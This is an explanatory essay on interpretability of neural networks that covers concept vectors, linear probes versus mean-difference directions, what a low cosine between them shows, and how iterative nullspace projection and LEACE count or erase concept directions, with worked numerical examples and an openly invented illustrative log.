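# One concept readable from many orthogonal directions: what a low cosine between two concept vectors shows

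## Concept vectors and what a low cosine between them is taken to show

A concept vector is a direction in a neural network's activation space that researchers take to stand for a human idea, such as "this statement is true" or "this review is positive". They use these vectors to detect what a language model represents and to steer its behaviour. They also compare vectors for the same concept from different contexts, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine near zero does not by itself establish the natural conclusion that the model's representation of the concept has changed, partly because of how researchers make these vectors.

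### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a list of d numbers called the activation. The activation is a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space, and d reaches several thousand in the models people study now.

To find a vector for truthfulness, a researcher runs many true and false statements through the model and records one activation for each. This gives two groups of activations, one per label. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, recorded activations at the last token of each text in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using question-and-answer pairs for truthfulness and Yelp reviews for sentiment.

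The simplest way to get a concept direction is to subtract the average activation of examples without the concept, μ₋, from the average activation of examples with it, μ₊. The result, δ = μ₊ − μ₋, is the mean-difference vector. The other common method is to train a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and predicts "concept present" when the sum passes a threshold. The weights form a vector w of length d, the probe direction. In work on image classifiers, "concept vector" usually means this probe direction. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, define it as the weight vector of a two-way linear classifier and note that such classifiers typically reach 80 to 95 per cent accuracy.

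A probe that works shows that a weighted sum of the activation's numbers can recover the concept. It does not show that the model relies on that information, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out in its review of probing. Researchers therefore also try steering, which means adding a multiple of a concept vector to the activation while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. They usually use the mean-difference vector for this.

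### Cosine, orthogonality and projection

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), it is 12 + 12 = 24. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths, 5 × 5 = 25, gives the cosine of the angle between them, 24/25 = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. For u and (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles.

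Projection splits a vector into a part along some direction and a remainder at right angles to it. For example, if the activation is a = (2, 1) and the unit direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the part of a along u is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6). Nullspace projection keeps only the remainder of each activation. A probe with weights along u then computes a dot product of zero for every activation and can't tell them apart.

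One reference point for a low cosine is the cosine between two unrelated directions, modeled as one fixed direction and one drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional space. If we rotate the axes so that the fixed direction is the first axis, the cosine equals the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of this vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and have the same mean by symmetry, so each averages 1/d. The cosine has mean 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. For d = 4096 that is 1/64, about 0.016, and roughly 95 per cent of random pairs have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031.

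A cosine of 0.2 in that space is low compared with 1, since only 4 per cent of one vector's squared length lies along the other. But it is also nearly 13 standard deviations from the value expected by chance, so it is hard to call the two vectors unrelated. The standard deviation used here, 0.016, is better treated as a lower limit on the chance spread than as a working threshold, because activations tend to vary much more along some directions than others, and unrelated vectors built from them will overlap more often than evenly drawn ones.

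### Where the signal lies and how best to read it

The two recipes generally give different vectors from the same data. Brain-imaging researchers ran into this earlier, with electrode readings in place of the numbers in an activation. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain it with a simple example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One channel records the signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat, x₁ = s + h, and another records the heartbeat alone, x₂ = h. The best reading of the signal is x₁ − x₂, because the subtraction cancels the heartbeat. The classifier's weights are therefore (1, −1), which weight the channel without the signal as heavily as the channel with it, while the signal itself lies along (1, 0). Haufe et al. call the direction in which a signal shows up in the data a pattern, and the weights that best extract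 it a filter.

For the standard textbook case there is an exact formula. Suppose both clouds are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction) with the same noise covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each coordinate varies within a class and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The best probe direction is then

w = Σ⁻¹δ

up to its length. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ shrinks the weight on noisy directions and raises it on quiet ones. The mean-difference vector δ gives the place where the signal lies, and w gives the best way to read it.

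The numerical example from the same paper has class means at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so δ = (3, 0). The two channels have variances 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The formula gives w proportional to (1, 2), which puts twice as much weight on the second channel, even though its mean is the same in both classes. The cosine between δ and w is 0.45. A probe along w separates the classes better than one along δ, with a d' (the distance between the class means along a direction, in units of the noise along it) of 4.63 against 2.97. For equal Gaussian classes accuracy is Φ(d'/2), where Φ is the normal distribution function, so the accuracies are about 99 and 93 per cent.

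The two recipes agree only when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, because only then is Σ⁻¹δ parallel to δ. This always holds if the noise is equal in every direction, but the noise in a language model need not be. Haufe and colleagues give uncorrelated channels as the condition, which is not quite right. If the channels are uncorrelated but have unequal variances, w still gives more weight to the lower-variance channels than δ does.

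The best probe direction w can change between contexts while the mean difference δ stays the same. If the class means of the example are kept and the covariance changes from −0.30 to +0.30, the best probe direction goes from (1, 2) to (1, −2), and the cosine between the two is −0.6. With covariances of −0.15 and +0.15, the two probe directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. The mean difference can also change while the best probe direction stays the same. If the noise in a new context were equal in all directions and the class means there differed along (1, 2), the best probe direction would be (1, 2), as in the original example, but the cosine between the old and new mean differences would be 0.45.

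Real recordings seem to behave this way. Haufe and colleagues report that datasets recorded from one person in one session frequently give considerably different filters, while the patterns stay fairly stable. They give no figures for the recordings, but they do for a simulation with 100 artificial datasets, 64 channels, and random noise that changed from one dataset to the next. Mean differences, and patterns recovered from classifiers, correlated with the true signal pattern at 0.96 to 0.99. The classifier weights correlated with it at 0.44 to 0.76, depending on the penalty used in training, and varied much more across datasets.

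Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same split inside image classifiers. They used images in which they could control the concept, for instance by printing a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. At every layer they tested, the mean difference had a higher cosine with the true concept direction than the classifier weights had, and the classifier weights separated the images better. Their "true" direction was the change in activation between paired images with and without the concept, which is a kind of mean difference. This favors the mean difference in the cosine comparison but does not affect the finding about separation.

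In language models, Σ has thousands of rows and researchers usually estimate it from fewer examples than that, so the estimate has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker deal with this by adding a constant λ to the diagonal of Σ before inverting. A large λ gives the mean difference, and a small λ gives something close to the best probe. In the two-channel example, setting λ to the average variance (0.585) gives a direction whose cosine is 0.93 with δ and 0.75 with the unregularised probe, so two people could analyse identical activations and both report "the probe direction" for vectors that differ this much.

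Sadeghi and Becker also steered with each direction in the family, scaling each one to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered best were closer to the mean difference than the directions that read best. So a low cosine between one researcher's probe direction and another's steering vector is more or less to be expected, and a comparison across contexts has to use the same recipe and training choices for both vectors.

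### The inference and its hidden premise

With the recipe held fixed, the argument from a low cosine goes like this:

1. In context A (a kind of prompt, a point in a conversation, a stage of training) a researcher computes a vector for the concept.
2. In context B the researcher computes a vector for the same concept by the same recipe.
3. The cosine between the two is low.
4. Therefore the model represents the concept differently in B.

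The step from 3 to 4 assumes that the concept has one direction in each context and that the recipe finds it. Otherwise, two different vectors could come from the same representation. The assumption seems plausible partly because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts linearly, but researchers state that hypothesis in more than one way. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) states it as the claim that concepts are directions, and uses the angles between probe weight vectors as evidence of how moral concepts relate. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* states it as the claim that concepts form linear subspaces, which may have many dimensions. If the subspace version is right, two vectors for one concept can be orthogonal and both be correct. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar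 and colleagues repeatedly fitted a gender classifier to word vectors and removed its direction, a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They concluded that gender occupied dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions.

Mean differences have the same problem. If δ is (1, 3, 0) in context A and (1, 0, 3) in context B, the cosine between the two is 0.1. The first coordinate carries the same signal in both contexts, and if the noise there is small, a probe on that coordinate alone can read the concept in either one. The cosine is low because the part of δ that changes between contexts is larger than the part that stays the same. The choice of examples alone can produce such a change. Nicolson and colleagues found that the set of negative examples, the ones without the concept, can substantially alter what a concept vector means.

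A low cosine is harder to interpret between two concept vectors than between two sentence vectors. *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (2026) compares a model's vector for a sentence before and after training on a second language, and treats a lower cosine as a greater departure from the baseline. Each sentence vector is an average of the vectors the model produces for the sentence's tokens. A researcher has to estimate a concept vector from a sample, so the cosine between two of them also reflects the sample, the noise and the estimation method.

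Even where the premise holds, "the representation changed" can mean three different things, and they call for different evidence.

The claim that a concept's direction has changed can mean three things. First, it can mean that the class means now differ along another direction, so δ has turned. The cosine between two mean-difference vectors measures this directly, subject to sampling noise and the choice of examples. Second, it can mean that the best direction for reading the concept has changed, so Σ⁻¹δ has turned. The cosine between two probe directions bears on this, but a change in the noise alone can turn Σ⁻¹δ, as the flipped covariance showed. Third, it can mean that the model now uses the concept differently, because later layers respond in a new way to the same component of the activation. Neither δ nor Σ contains that information. Nicolson and colleagues separate the question of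 whether a network represents a concept from the question of whether it uses the concept for its prediction. They define vectors from two layers as the same if adding one at the earlier layer has the same downstream result as adding the other at the later layer.

Some current claims of change rest on a measure other than a cosine. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe for factuality on general yes/no questions and kept its direction fixed. They then replayed conversations to Google's Gemma 3 model, including one in which an AI discusses its own consciousness, and scored factual and non-factual answers to new questions along that direction. The factual answers still scored higher on general science questions, but the non-factual answers scored higher on questions about the conversation's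 own topic. The researchers' measure sums, over the questions, the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the non-factual one. The threshold cancels in the subtraction, so the sum is the number of questions times w·δ, where δ comes from the conversation and w from the yes/no training questions. They had put the training questions to the model both on their own and after a prompt telling it to give the opposite of each real answer.

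A negative value means that the signal has reversed along w, which is a much more specific result than a cosine near zero. The stable results on general questions make it unlikely that the probe had stopped working. The negative value is therefore evidence that the signal moved, but another direction might still separate factual from non-factual answers on the conversation's topic. Ruling that out would require fitting a new probe inside the conversation.

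The same study also found that steering along a representational direction could have dramatically different effects at different points in a conversation. The model's response can therefore differ even when the steering vectors are identical and their cosine is 1.

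## Removing a probe's direction and fitting again

A researcher with a working probe can check whether the concept is readable from other directions by removing the probe's direction from every activation and training a new probe on what remains. The new probe usually works. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tried this on small networks that track a running state, such as whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd or even. In 58 of 60 runs, the second probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first one's.

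Ravfogel and colleagues developed INLP to keep information such as gender or race out of the inputs to a classifier. The list of orthogonal directions it produces was a by-product, but some later researchers have treated its length as a measure of the concept.

### The procedure

INLP takes a set of activations, a label for each one and a maximum number of rounds. For a concept with two values, a round goes like this:

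1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the current activations.
2. Scale its weight vector w to length 1 and add it to a list.
3. Go back to the original activations and delete their components along every direction in the list.
4. Return to step 1 with the result. Stop when no classifier beats a constant guess, or when the rounds run out.

Deleting one direction means multiplying each activation a by the matrix P = I − wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and wwᵀ is the d-by-d matrix with entries wᵢwⱼ. This gives Pa = a − (w·a)w, the projection from the previous section. It moves each activation to the nearest point on the hyperplane w·x = 0, where the classifier's score is constant, so it changes the distances between activations as little as possible.

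In the two-channel example from the previous section, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the best probe lies along (1, 2), with an accuracy of 99 per cent. Deleting that direction moves the means to (1.2, −0.6) and (−1.2, 0.6) and puts all the data on the line through (2, −1). A new probe along that line has a d' of 2.58 and an accuracy of about 90 per cent. Deleting the second direction too sets every activation to zero, so a third probe does no better than chance. The procedure therefore finds two orthogonal directions for the concept, although its class means differ along only one. The second probe works because the first probe's direction was not the direction in which the means differ, so deleting it only shortened the mean difference from 3 to 2.68.

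The two probes in the example are orthogonal, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. Gradient descent trains a linear classifier by adding multiples of the training activations to its weights. If every activation is orthogonal to w₁, these updates are too, so weights that start at zero never gain a component along w₁. The proof assumes a convex loss (a training objective whose local minima are all global minima) and weights that start at zero. If the weights start at random values and training doesn't penalize large weights, any initial component along w₁ remains, because no update can change it.

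Standardising the activations can also break the orthogonality. Many researchers divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before training, so the learned weights have to be divided by the same standard deviations to give a direction in the original space. Jiang points out that deleting the unconverted weights removes a different direction from the one the probe used. After the conversion, two successive directions are generally no longer orthogonal.

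This is why step 3 goes back to the original activations. If the directions were exactly orthogonal, multiplying the projection matrices would be enough, since P₂P₁ = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ when w₁·w₂ = 0. If they are not, deleting w₂ can reintroduce a component along w₁. For example, with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (2, 1), deleting w₁ gives (0, 1). Deleting w₂ from that gives (−0.48, 0.36), which has a component of −0.48 along w₁.

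Ravfogel and colleagues avoid the problem by summing the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ over all the collected directions and projecting the original activations onto the nullspace of the sum S. For any vector v, v·Sv = (w₁·v)² + (w₂·v)² + …, which is zero only when v is orthogonal to every collected direction. Deleted directions can't come back, and rounding errors don't accumulate from one round to the next.

The shortcut can go badly wrong. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, built artificial four-dimensional data in which deleting the right two dimensions is enough to remove the target. They deleted two directions per round and multiplied the projections together, as an earlier study of video models had done. In one version of the data, the probes kept passing for 5.75 rounds on average. At two directions per round, that is more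 than eleven directions in a four-dimensional space, yet about two of the four dimensions had survived all the deletions.

### The 2020 experiments

Ravfogel and colleagues first tried INLP on GloVe, which assigns each word one fixed vector. The code repository *nullspace projection* uses the 300-dimensional version. The researchers took the 150,000 most common words and measured how far each one lay along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" as male, the 7,500 furthest towards "she" as female, and another 7,500 as neutral. They kept 30 per cent of the words for testing.

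Before any direction was removed, a linear classifier told male from female words with 100 per cent accuracy, because each word had been labelled by its position along a single direction. Ravfogel's web post about the method, *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, reports 86 per cent accuracy after the first learned direction was removed. The paper reports 54.4 per cent after ten rounds and 49.3 per cent after 35. Although a single direction determined the labels, it took dozens of rounds to reduce the classifier to guessing.

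They also deleted ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man". Accuracy was then 80.7 per cent, compared with 54.4 per cent after ten rounds of deleting learned directions. They concluded that gender shows up in many subtle ways that people would not think of. The comparison may somewhat favour the learned directions, because the classifier had three classes and so three weight vectors, and each round deletes all of them. Ten rounds could therefore have deleted up to 30 directions, and 35 rounds up to 105 of the 300, although Ravfogel's post gives the number as 35.

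The GloVe runs are at the lower end of the paper's "dozens to hundreds" of directions. The upper end comes from a second experiment, on 393,423 short biographies labelled with each subject's gender and profession. To remove gender, the researchers trained 100 classifiers on word counts, 150 on summed word vectors, and 300 on 768-dimensional vectors from the language model BERT. Accuracy at predicting profession from the BERT vectors fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell by about half.

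But the researchers set the number of rounds in advance, and they call their choice of it "somehow arbitrary" in an appendix about another experiment. In the biography experiment, they also trained each classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession, because gender can be unreadable across the whole dataset and still readable among nurses. So 300 is the number of deletions they chose to make, which doesn't show how many were necessary.

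Their stopping point also concerns only linear classifiers. After the 35 rounds on GloVe, a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy, although another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, could only guess. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, found a similar discrepancy with a different linear deletion method on BERT. Their linear probe's accuracy fell from 99.95 to 48.7 per cent. But the score on a test of whether "male" words lie closer to career words and "female" words closer to family words fell only from 1.17 to 1.13, where anything above 0.8 counts as a large bias.

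### Choices that change the result

Any linear classifier gives a direction to delete. Logistic regression and linear support vector machines are the usual choices. With a penalty on large weights, each has a single best solution, so a converged fit shouldn't depend on the random seed, though in practice fits often do. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that the starting weights and the seed determined how many rounds INLP needed, and their runs needed more rounds than the experiments they were repeating. A solver that runs to convergence avoids most of this variation. Training a classifier of a different type on the final activations can catch one that stopped too early. Some methods delete the concept with a single projection computed from the class statistics, so they don't need repeated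 rounds.

If regularisation, the penalty on large weights, is too strong, even the first probe does badly and the run ends too soon. If it is too weak, the weights fit accidents of the sample, and training accuracy is much higher than held-out accuracy. Jiang chose the strength by testing values of C, where a smaller C is a stronger penalty, on the hardest case, with 64,000 training examples and 11 classes. C = 1 worked, C = 0.1 lowered accuracy, and C = 1/n, with n the number of examples, lowered one layer's accuracy from 0.978 to 0.418. Jiang also recorded the number of solver iterations for each fit and discarded any case in which a layer failed to converge. The signal weakens with each deletion, so the best C can change during the run, and Jin and colleagues chose it again at every round in some of their tests.

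Each text must be entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Two tokens from the same sentence have similar activations, so if they are split between the sets, the probe can score well by fitting features of that sentence. Jiang therefore assigns whole sequences to one set or the other before separating them into positions. Jin and colleagues go further in their strictest test and use three separate groups of examples, one to find the directions, one to train a fresh probe and one to score it.

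They also measured how the result depends on the number of examples used to estimate the first direction. Their artificial data had 1,024 dimensions, and only the first carried the concept, so deleting that dimension would remove the concept completely. They estimated the direction from a sample, deleted it, fitted a new probe, and scored that probe by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The new probe scored 0.881 when the direction was estimated from 100 examples, and still scored 0.572 with 8,000. When they deleted the true direction, it scored 0.499. A second probe can therefore work because the first direction was estimated slightly wrong.

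The number of directions found depends on the stopping rule. A fixed number of rounds is easy to reproduce but doesn't depend on the data. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) instead stops when a classifier's accuracy on a development set is no more than one point above that of always guessing the most common label. This rule needs a large development set. With 200 examples in two equal classes, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so a probe that guesses at random will score above 51 per cent more than one time in three. Reducing the standard deviation to half a point takes 10,000 examples. An unlucky low score can also end the run early, so it is safer to require several low scores in a row.

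Many runs end before probe accuracy falls to chance. Jiang set a limit of 100 deletions in networks with 128 dimensions. On a task that involves counting open brackets, every run hit the limit, and newly fitted probes still scored between 31 and 45 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for chance. With pretrained models and a limit of 256 deletions, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance. A run that hits the limit of 100 should be reported as "at least 100 directions", together with the remaining accuracy.

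The other score to log at every round is the length of the remaining difference between the class means, computed on held-out examples. If the means are equal, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on a convex loss such as the logistic loss, because both classes have the same average score and giving every example that average cannot raise the loss. Accuracy can still be above chance. Suppose one class has the value 3 for a quarter of its examples and −1 for the rest, and the other has −3 for a quarter and 1 for the rest. Both means are zero, but a threshold at zero classifies 75 per cent of examples correctly. Accuracy on a small test set can also be at chance while a real difference between the means remains. Any use of "linearly guarded" therefore needs to specify the score it refers to.

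### Random labels and the shuffled-label control

Held-out data are essential because training accuracy can stay at 100 per cent even when the inputs carry no information about the labels. A linear classifier in d dimensions has d + 1 adjustable numbers, its weights and its threshold. With d + 1 examples or fewer, it can in general fit any set of labels exactly, even random ones. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that, for n points with no special alignment, the share of all possible labellings that a linear classifier can separate perfectly equals the probability of getting at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. That share is exactly one half at n = 2(d + 1), about twice the dimension, and falls quickly around that point. For d = 4096, a random labelling is separable about 98 per cent of the time with 8,000 examples and about 1 per cent of the time with 8,400.

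INLP removes one dimension per round, so with few examples a probe can keep fitting the training data for many rounds. With 2,000 examples and d = 4096, even random labels stay separable until about 1,000 dimensions are left. A researcher who relied on training accuracy would therefore count some 3,100 orthogonal "concept directions" for random labels. The GloVe experiment had far too many examples for this to happen, with about 11,000 training words in 300 dimensions. But it can easily happen with a few hundred prompts and a model with thousands of dimensions.

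Rerunning the whole procedure with shuffled labels, but the same activations, split, penalty and stopping rule, exposes the problem. Any direction the shuffled run accepts is a false positive, and the spread of the run's held-out scores shows how far from 50 per cent a useless probe can score. The idea goes back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, in which Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on random labels and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still defines selectivity this way.

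Hewitt and Liang attached their random labels to word types, so the same word always had the same label. Similarly, if the real label belongs to a whole text, the shuffle should move labels between texts and give every token in a text the same label. Shuffling token by token makes the random task harder to memorise than the real one, so the control will look better than it should.

The control also has to use the same activations as the real run. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a randomly initialised one, so a control score from another model or layer can't be used instead. Shuffling the labels also can't detect a confound. If the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones, a probe for length will score well on held-out data and poorly on shuffled labels, just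 as a probe for truth would. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has seen benchmark questions in training, therefore adds a second control, the best classifier the researchers can build from surface features alone.

### A specimen log

The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern expected from the arithmetic above. The activations have 1,024 dimensions. The training and held-out sets have 1,600 texts each, and half of the texts contain the concept. The length of the mean difference is measured on the held-out texts and given as a fraction of its length before any deletion.

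| Directions deleted | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Mean difference left | Training accuracy, shuffled labels | Held-out accuracy, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96.1% | 1.00 | 100% | 50.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 93.4% | 0.97 | 100% | 49.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 81.0% | 0.71 | 100% | 50.4% |
| 30 | 100% | 63.2% | 0.40 | 100% | 48.8% |
| 60 | 100% | 52.1% | 0.23 | 100% | 51.3% |
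| 80 | 100% | 51.4% | 0.22 | 100% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 100% | 50.6% | 0.21 | 100% | 49.5% |

The two training columns are identical and would stay at or near 100 per cent until about 225 deletions, when the number of remaining dimensions falls to half the number of training texts. The useful information is in the held-out column. With 1,600 texts, accuracy from guessing has a standard deviation of 1.25 points, so the 52.1 per cent after 60 deletions is within the range of chance. A researcher who stops there would report 60 directions, while one who follows the one-point rule would continue until somewhere between 80 and 100.

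The mean difference doesn't go to zero, because the averages of two finite samples always differ a little. With shuffled held-out labels it is about 0.21, and with the real labels it is close to that floor after 60 deletions.

It also helps to record the largest cosine between the new probe and any earlier direction, which should be zero up to rounding error. Another useful column is the rank of I − P, the number of dimensions actually deleted, which should go up by one each round when the concept has two values. If the rank stops rising while the probes keep passing, the code is probably multiplying projections together.

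## Why further orthogonal probes succeed, and what their number measures

An INLP run can need sixty deletions before its probes fail even when the concept shifts activations along a single direction, so the count does not show that the model spreads the concept over sixty dimensions. Many mutually orthogonal directions can overlap with one signal, and the direction INLP deletes is usually not the one along which the signal lies.

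### One signal and sixteen orthogonal probes

Suppose a concept shifts the average activation by 10 units along one direction, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe along that direction has a d' of 10 and is almost never wrong. A probe whose cosine with that direction is c measures a shift of 10c with the same noise, so its d' is 10c.

The squared cosines between a vector and a complete set of orthogonal directions add up to 1. Sixteen orthogonal directions can therefore each have a cosine of 1/4 with the signal, since 16 × 1/16 = 1. In four dimensions, for example, (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) are orthogonal to each other, and each has a cosine of 1/2 with the first axis. Doubling this pattern twice gives sixteen directions in sixteen dimensions, each with a cosine of 1/4 with the first axis. A probe along any one of them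 has a d' of 2.5 and an accuracy of Φ(1.25), or about 89 per cent.

If two researchers each used one of these directions, both would have a good probe, and the cosine between their probes would be exactly 0, even though the concept has only one direction. The squares of the d' values along orthogonal directions add up to at most 10² = 100, so an activation with enough dimensions can have 100 orthogonal directions with a d' of 1 (69 per cent accuracy), or nearly 1,600 with 55 per cent accuracy.

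INLP would not find the sixteen directions here. When the noise is equal in every direction, the best probe is the signal direction itself, and deleting it ends the run after one round. Deleting only one of the sixteen would lower the best probe's d' from 10 to √(100 − 6.25), or about 9.7. So a second, orthogonal probe that works is weak evidence of a second signal. The length of an INLP run depends mostly on the shape of the noise.

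### What INLP leaves behind

Let S and N be independent standard normal variables, and let the activation be X = (S + N, N). The concept is present when S is positive. This is Haufe and colleagues' heartbeat example again, with N as the heartbeat.

The weights (1, −1) give a score of exactly S, so the first probe is always right. Deleting its direction leaves only the component along (1, 1), where the score is S + 2N, which has a correlation of 1/√5 with S. Two jointly normal variables with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so a second probe, orthogonal to the first, is right about 65 per cent of the time.

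The mean difference lies along (1, 0), because N has the same average in both classes. Deleting this direction alone is enough to reduce any later probe to chance, because it leaves (0, N), which carries no information about S.

Deleting a probe direction w shortens the mean difference δ to |δ| sin θ, where θ is the angle between w and δ. In this example θ is 45 degrees, so δ keeps 71 per cent of its length. The deletion removes δ entirely only when w and δ are parallel.

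For Gaussian classes that share a covariance Σ, we can calculate how many rounds INLP would need with unlimited data. We rotate the axes so that the noise on different axes is uncorrelated, and write vᵢ for the noise variance on axis i and δᵢ for the difference between the class means along that axis. INLP needs as many rounds as there are different values of vᵢ among the axes where δᵢ is not zero.

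The first probe is Σ⁻¹δ. Solving for the second, with the condition that it be orthogonal to the first, gives a combination of Σ⁻¹δ and Σ⁻²δ, and every later round adds one more power of Σ⁻¹. The run ends once δ itself is a combination of the deleted directions. After k rounds, that requires numbers c₁, …, cₖ such that

1 = c₁/vᵢ + c₂/vᵢ² + … + cₖ/vᵢᵏ

on every axis where δᵢ is not zero. This is a polynomial equation of degree k in 1/vᵢ. It has at most k solutions, so k rounds can cover at most k different variances, and a suitable choice of the numbers covers exactly k.

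The count is one when the noise is equal in every direction, and two in the two-channel examples. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the noise variances are unlikely to be exactly equal on any two axes, and δ will have some component, however small, on nearly all of them. The exact count is then about 4,096 for almost any binary concept. Real runs stop earlier because the remaining signal becomes too weak to detect in the sample, and because classifiers only approximate Σ⁻¹δ. The number they stop at measures how fast the signal fades under this particular noise, with this sample and this stopping rule.

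### Two copies or one diagonal direction

A second orthogonal probe can work even if the model doesn't store the concept twice. Take a label y that is +1 or −1, and an activation h = (y, y). If we delete the first coordinate, a probe on the second still works perfectly. But every activation lies on the line through (1, 1), so deleting that one direction removes the label completely. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the same activations are (√2 y, 0), with the label in one coordinate and zero in the other.

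"Two copies" and "one diagonal direction" describe the same data, and we can't distinguish them by analyzing the activations alone. Any difference would lie in the rest of the model, where later layers might read the two coordinates separately or read only their sum.

The INLP count can change with the noise even when the number of copies of the label stays the same. If both coordinates carry the label with independent noise of variance 1, the best probe is (1, 1), which is also the direction of the mean difference, so INLP stops after one round. If the second coordinate's noise has variance 4 instead, the best probe is (4, 1), with an accuracy of 87 per cent. Deleting that direction leaves a second probe along (1, −4) with an accuracy of about 64 per cent, so the count rises to two.

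### The equal-means theorem

In the examples so far, deleting the mean difference removes everything that a linear probe can read. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved more generally in *LEACE* that no linear predictor beats the best constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation.

The "if" half extends the argument given earlier for two classes. Replacing each score by its class's average can't raise a convex loss (Jensen's inequality), and when the class means are equal, those averages are all the same.

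To prove the "only if" half, we need just one convex loss on which a linear predictor beats the best constant guess whenever the means differ. Cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression, is one. With two classes, the best constant guess gives every example the probability p, the share of examples that have the concept. At that guess, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)δ, so if δ is not zero, a small step of the weights along δ lowers the loss.

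By the theorem, a linear edit of the activations removes the concept, in this sense, exactly when it sends every difference between class means to zero. A binary concept has only one such difference, so one deletion is enough in the population, whatever the shape of the noise. With K classes, the differences span at most K − 1 dimensions, so K − 1 deletions are enough.

Several edits satisfy the condition. Mean Projection, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues introduced, deletes δ from each activation as INLP deletes w. LEACE, the method of Belrose and colleagues, chooses the edit that changes the activations least on average, and their proof covers every notion of length that comes from an inner product. For a binary concept their formula reduces to

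x − δ · (w · (x − μ)) / (w · δ)

where μ is the overall mean activation and w is the best probe direction. LEACE therefore reads the signal along w and subtracts it along δ. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, it uses the filter to measure the signal and the pattern to take it out.

The edits give different results on X = (S + N, N):

| Edit | Activation afterwards | Average squared change | Best new linear probe |
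|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (S/2 + N, S/2 + N) | 0.5 | 65% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | 50% |
| Mean Projection | (0, N) | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | (N, N) | 1 | 50% |

INLP's first round makes the smallest change of all but leaves part of the signal. The second round removes N along with the rest of S, which does unnecessary damage if anything downstream depends on N.

The gap grows with the number of classes. Belrose and colleagues repeated an experiment on part-of-speech tags in the language model BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions. There were 18 tags, so LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, and a classifier trained afterwards still did better than always guessing the most common tag. The 360 deleted dimensions are not evidence that part of speech takes up nearly half of BERT's activation space.

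### Estimated means

The theorem applies to exact means. Deleting an estimated δ leaves a small part of the true δ, which is why second probes worked in the artificial data of Jin and colleagues. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) show that when the signal is strong, the squared length of this remainder, measured in units of the noise, grows in proportion to d/n and does not depend on the signal's strength. Here n is the number of examples used to fit the deletion.

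With equal noise in every direction and two classes of equal size, the remaining d' is about 2√(d/n). If there are as many examples as dimensions, an ideal second probe would have a d' of 2 and an accuracy of 84 per cent, even though the concept has one direction and the researcher has deleted the best estimate of it. A probe fitted to a finite sample would be less accurate.

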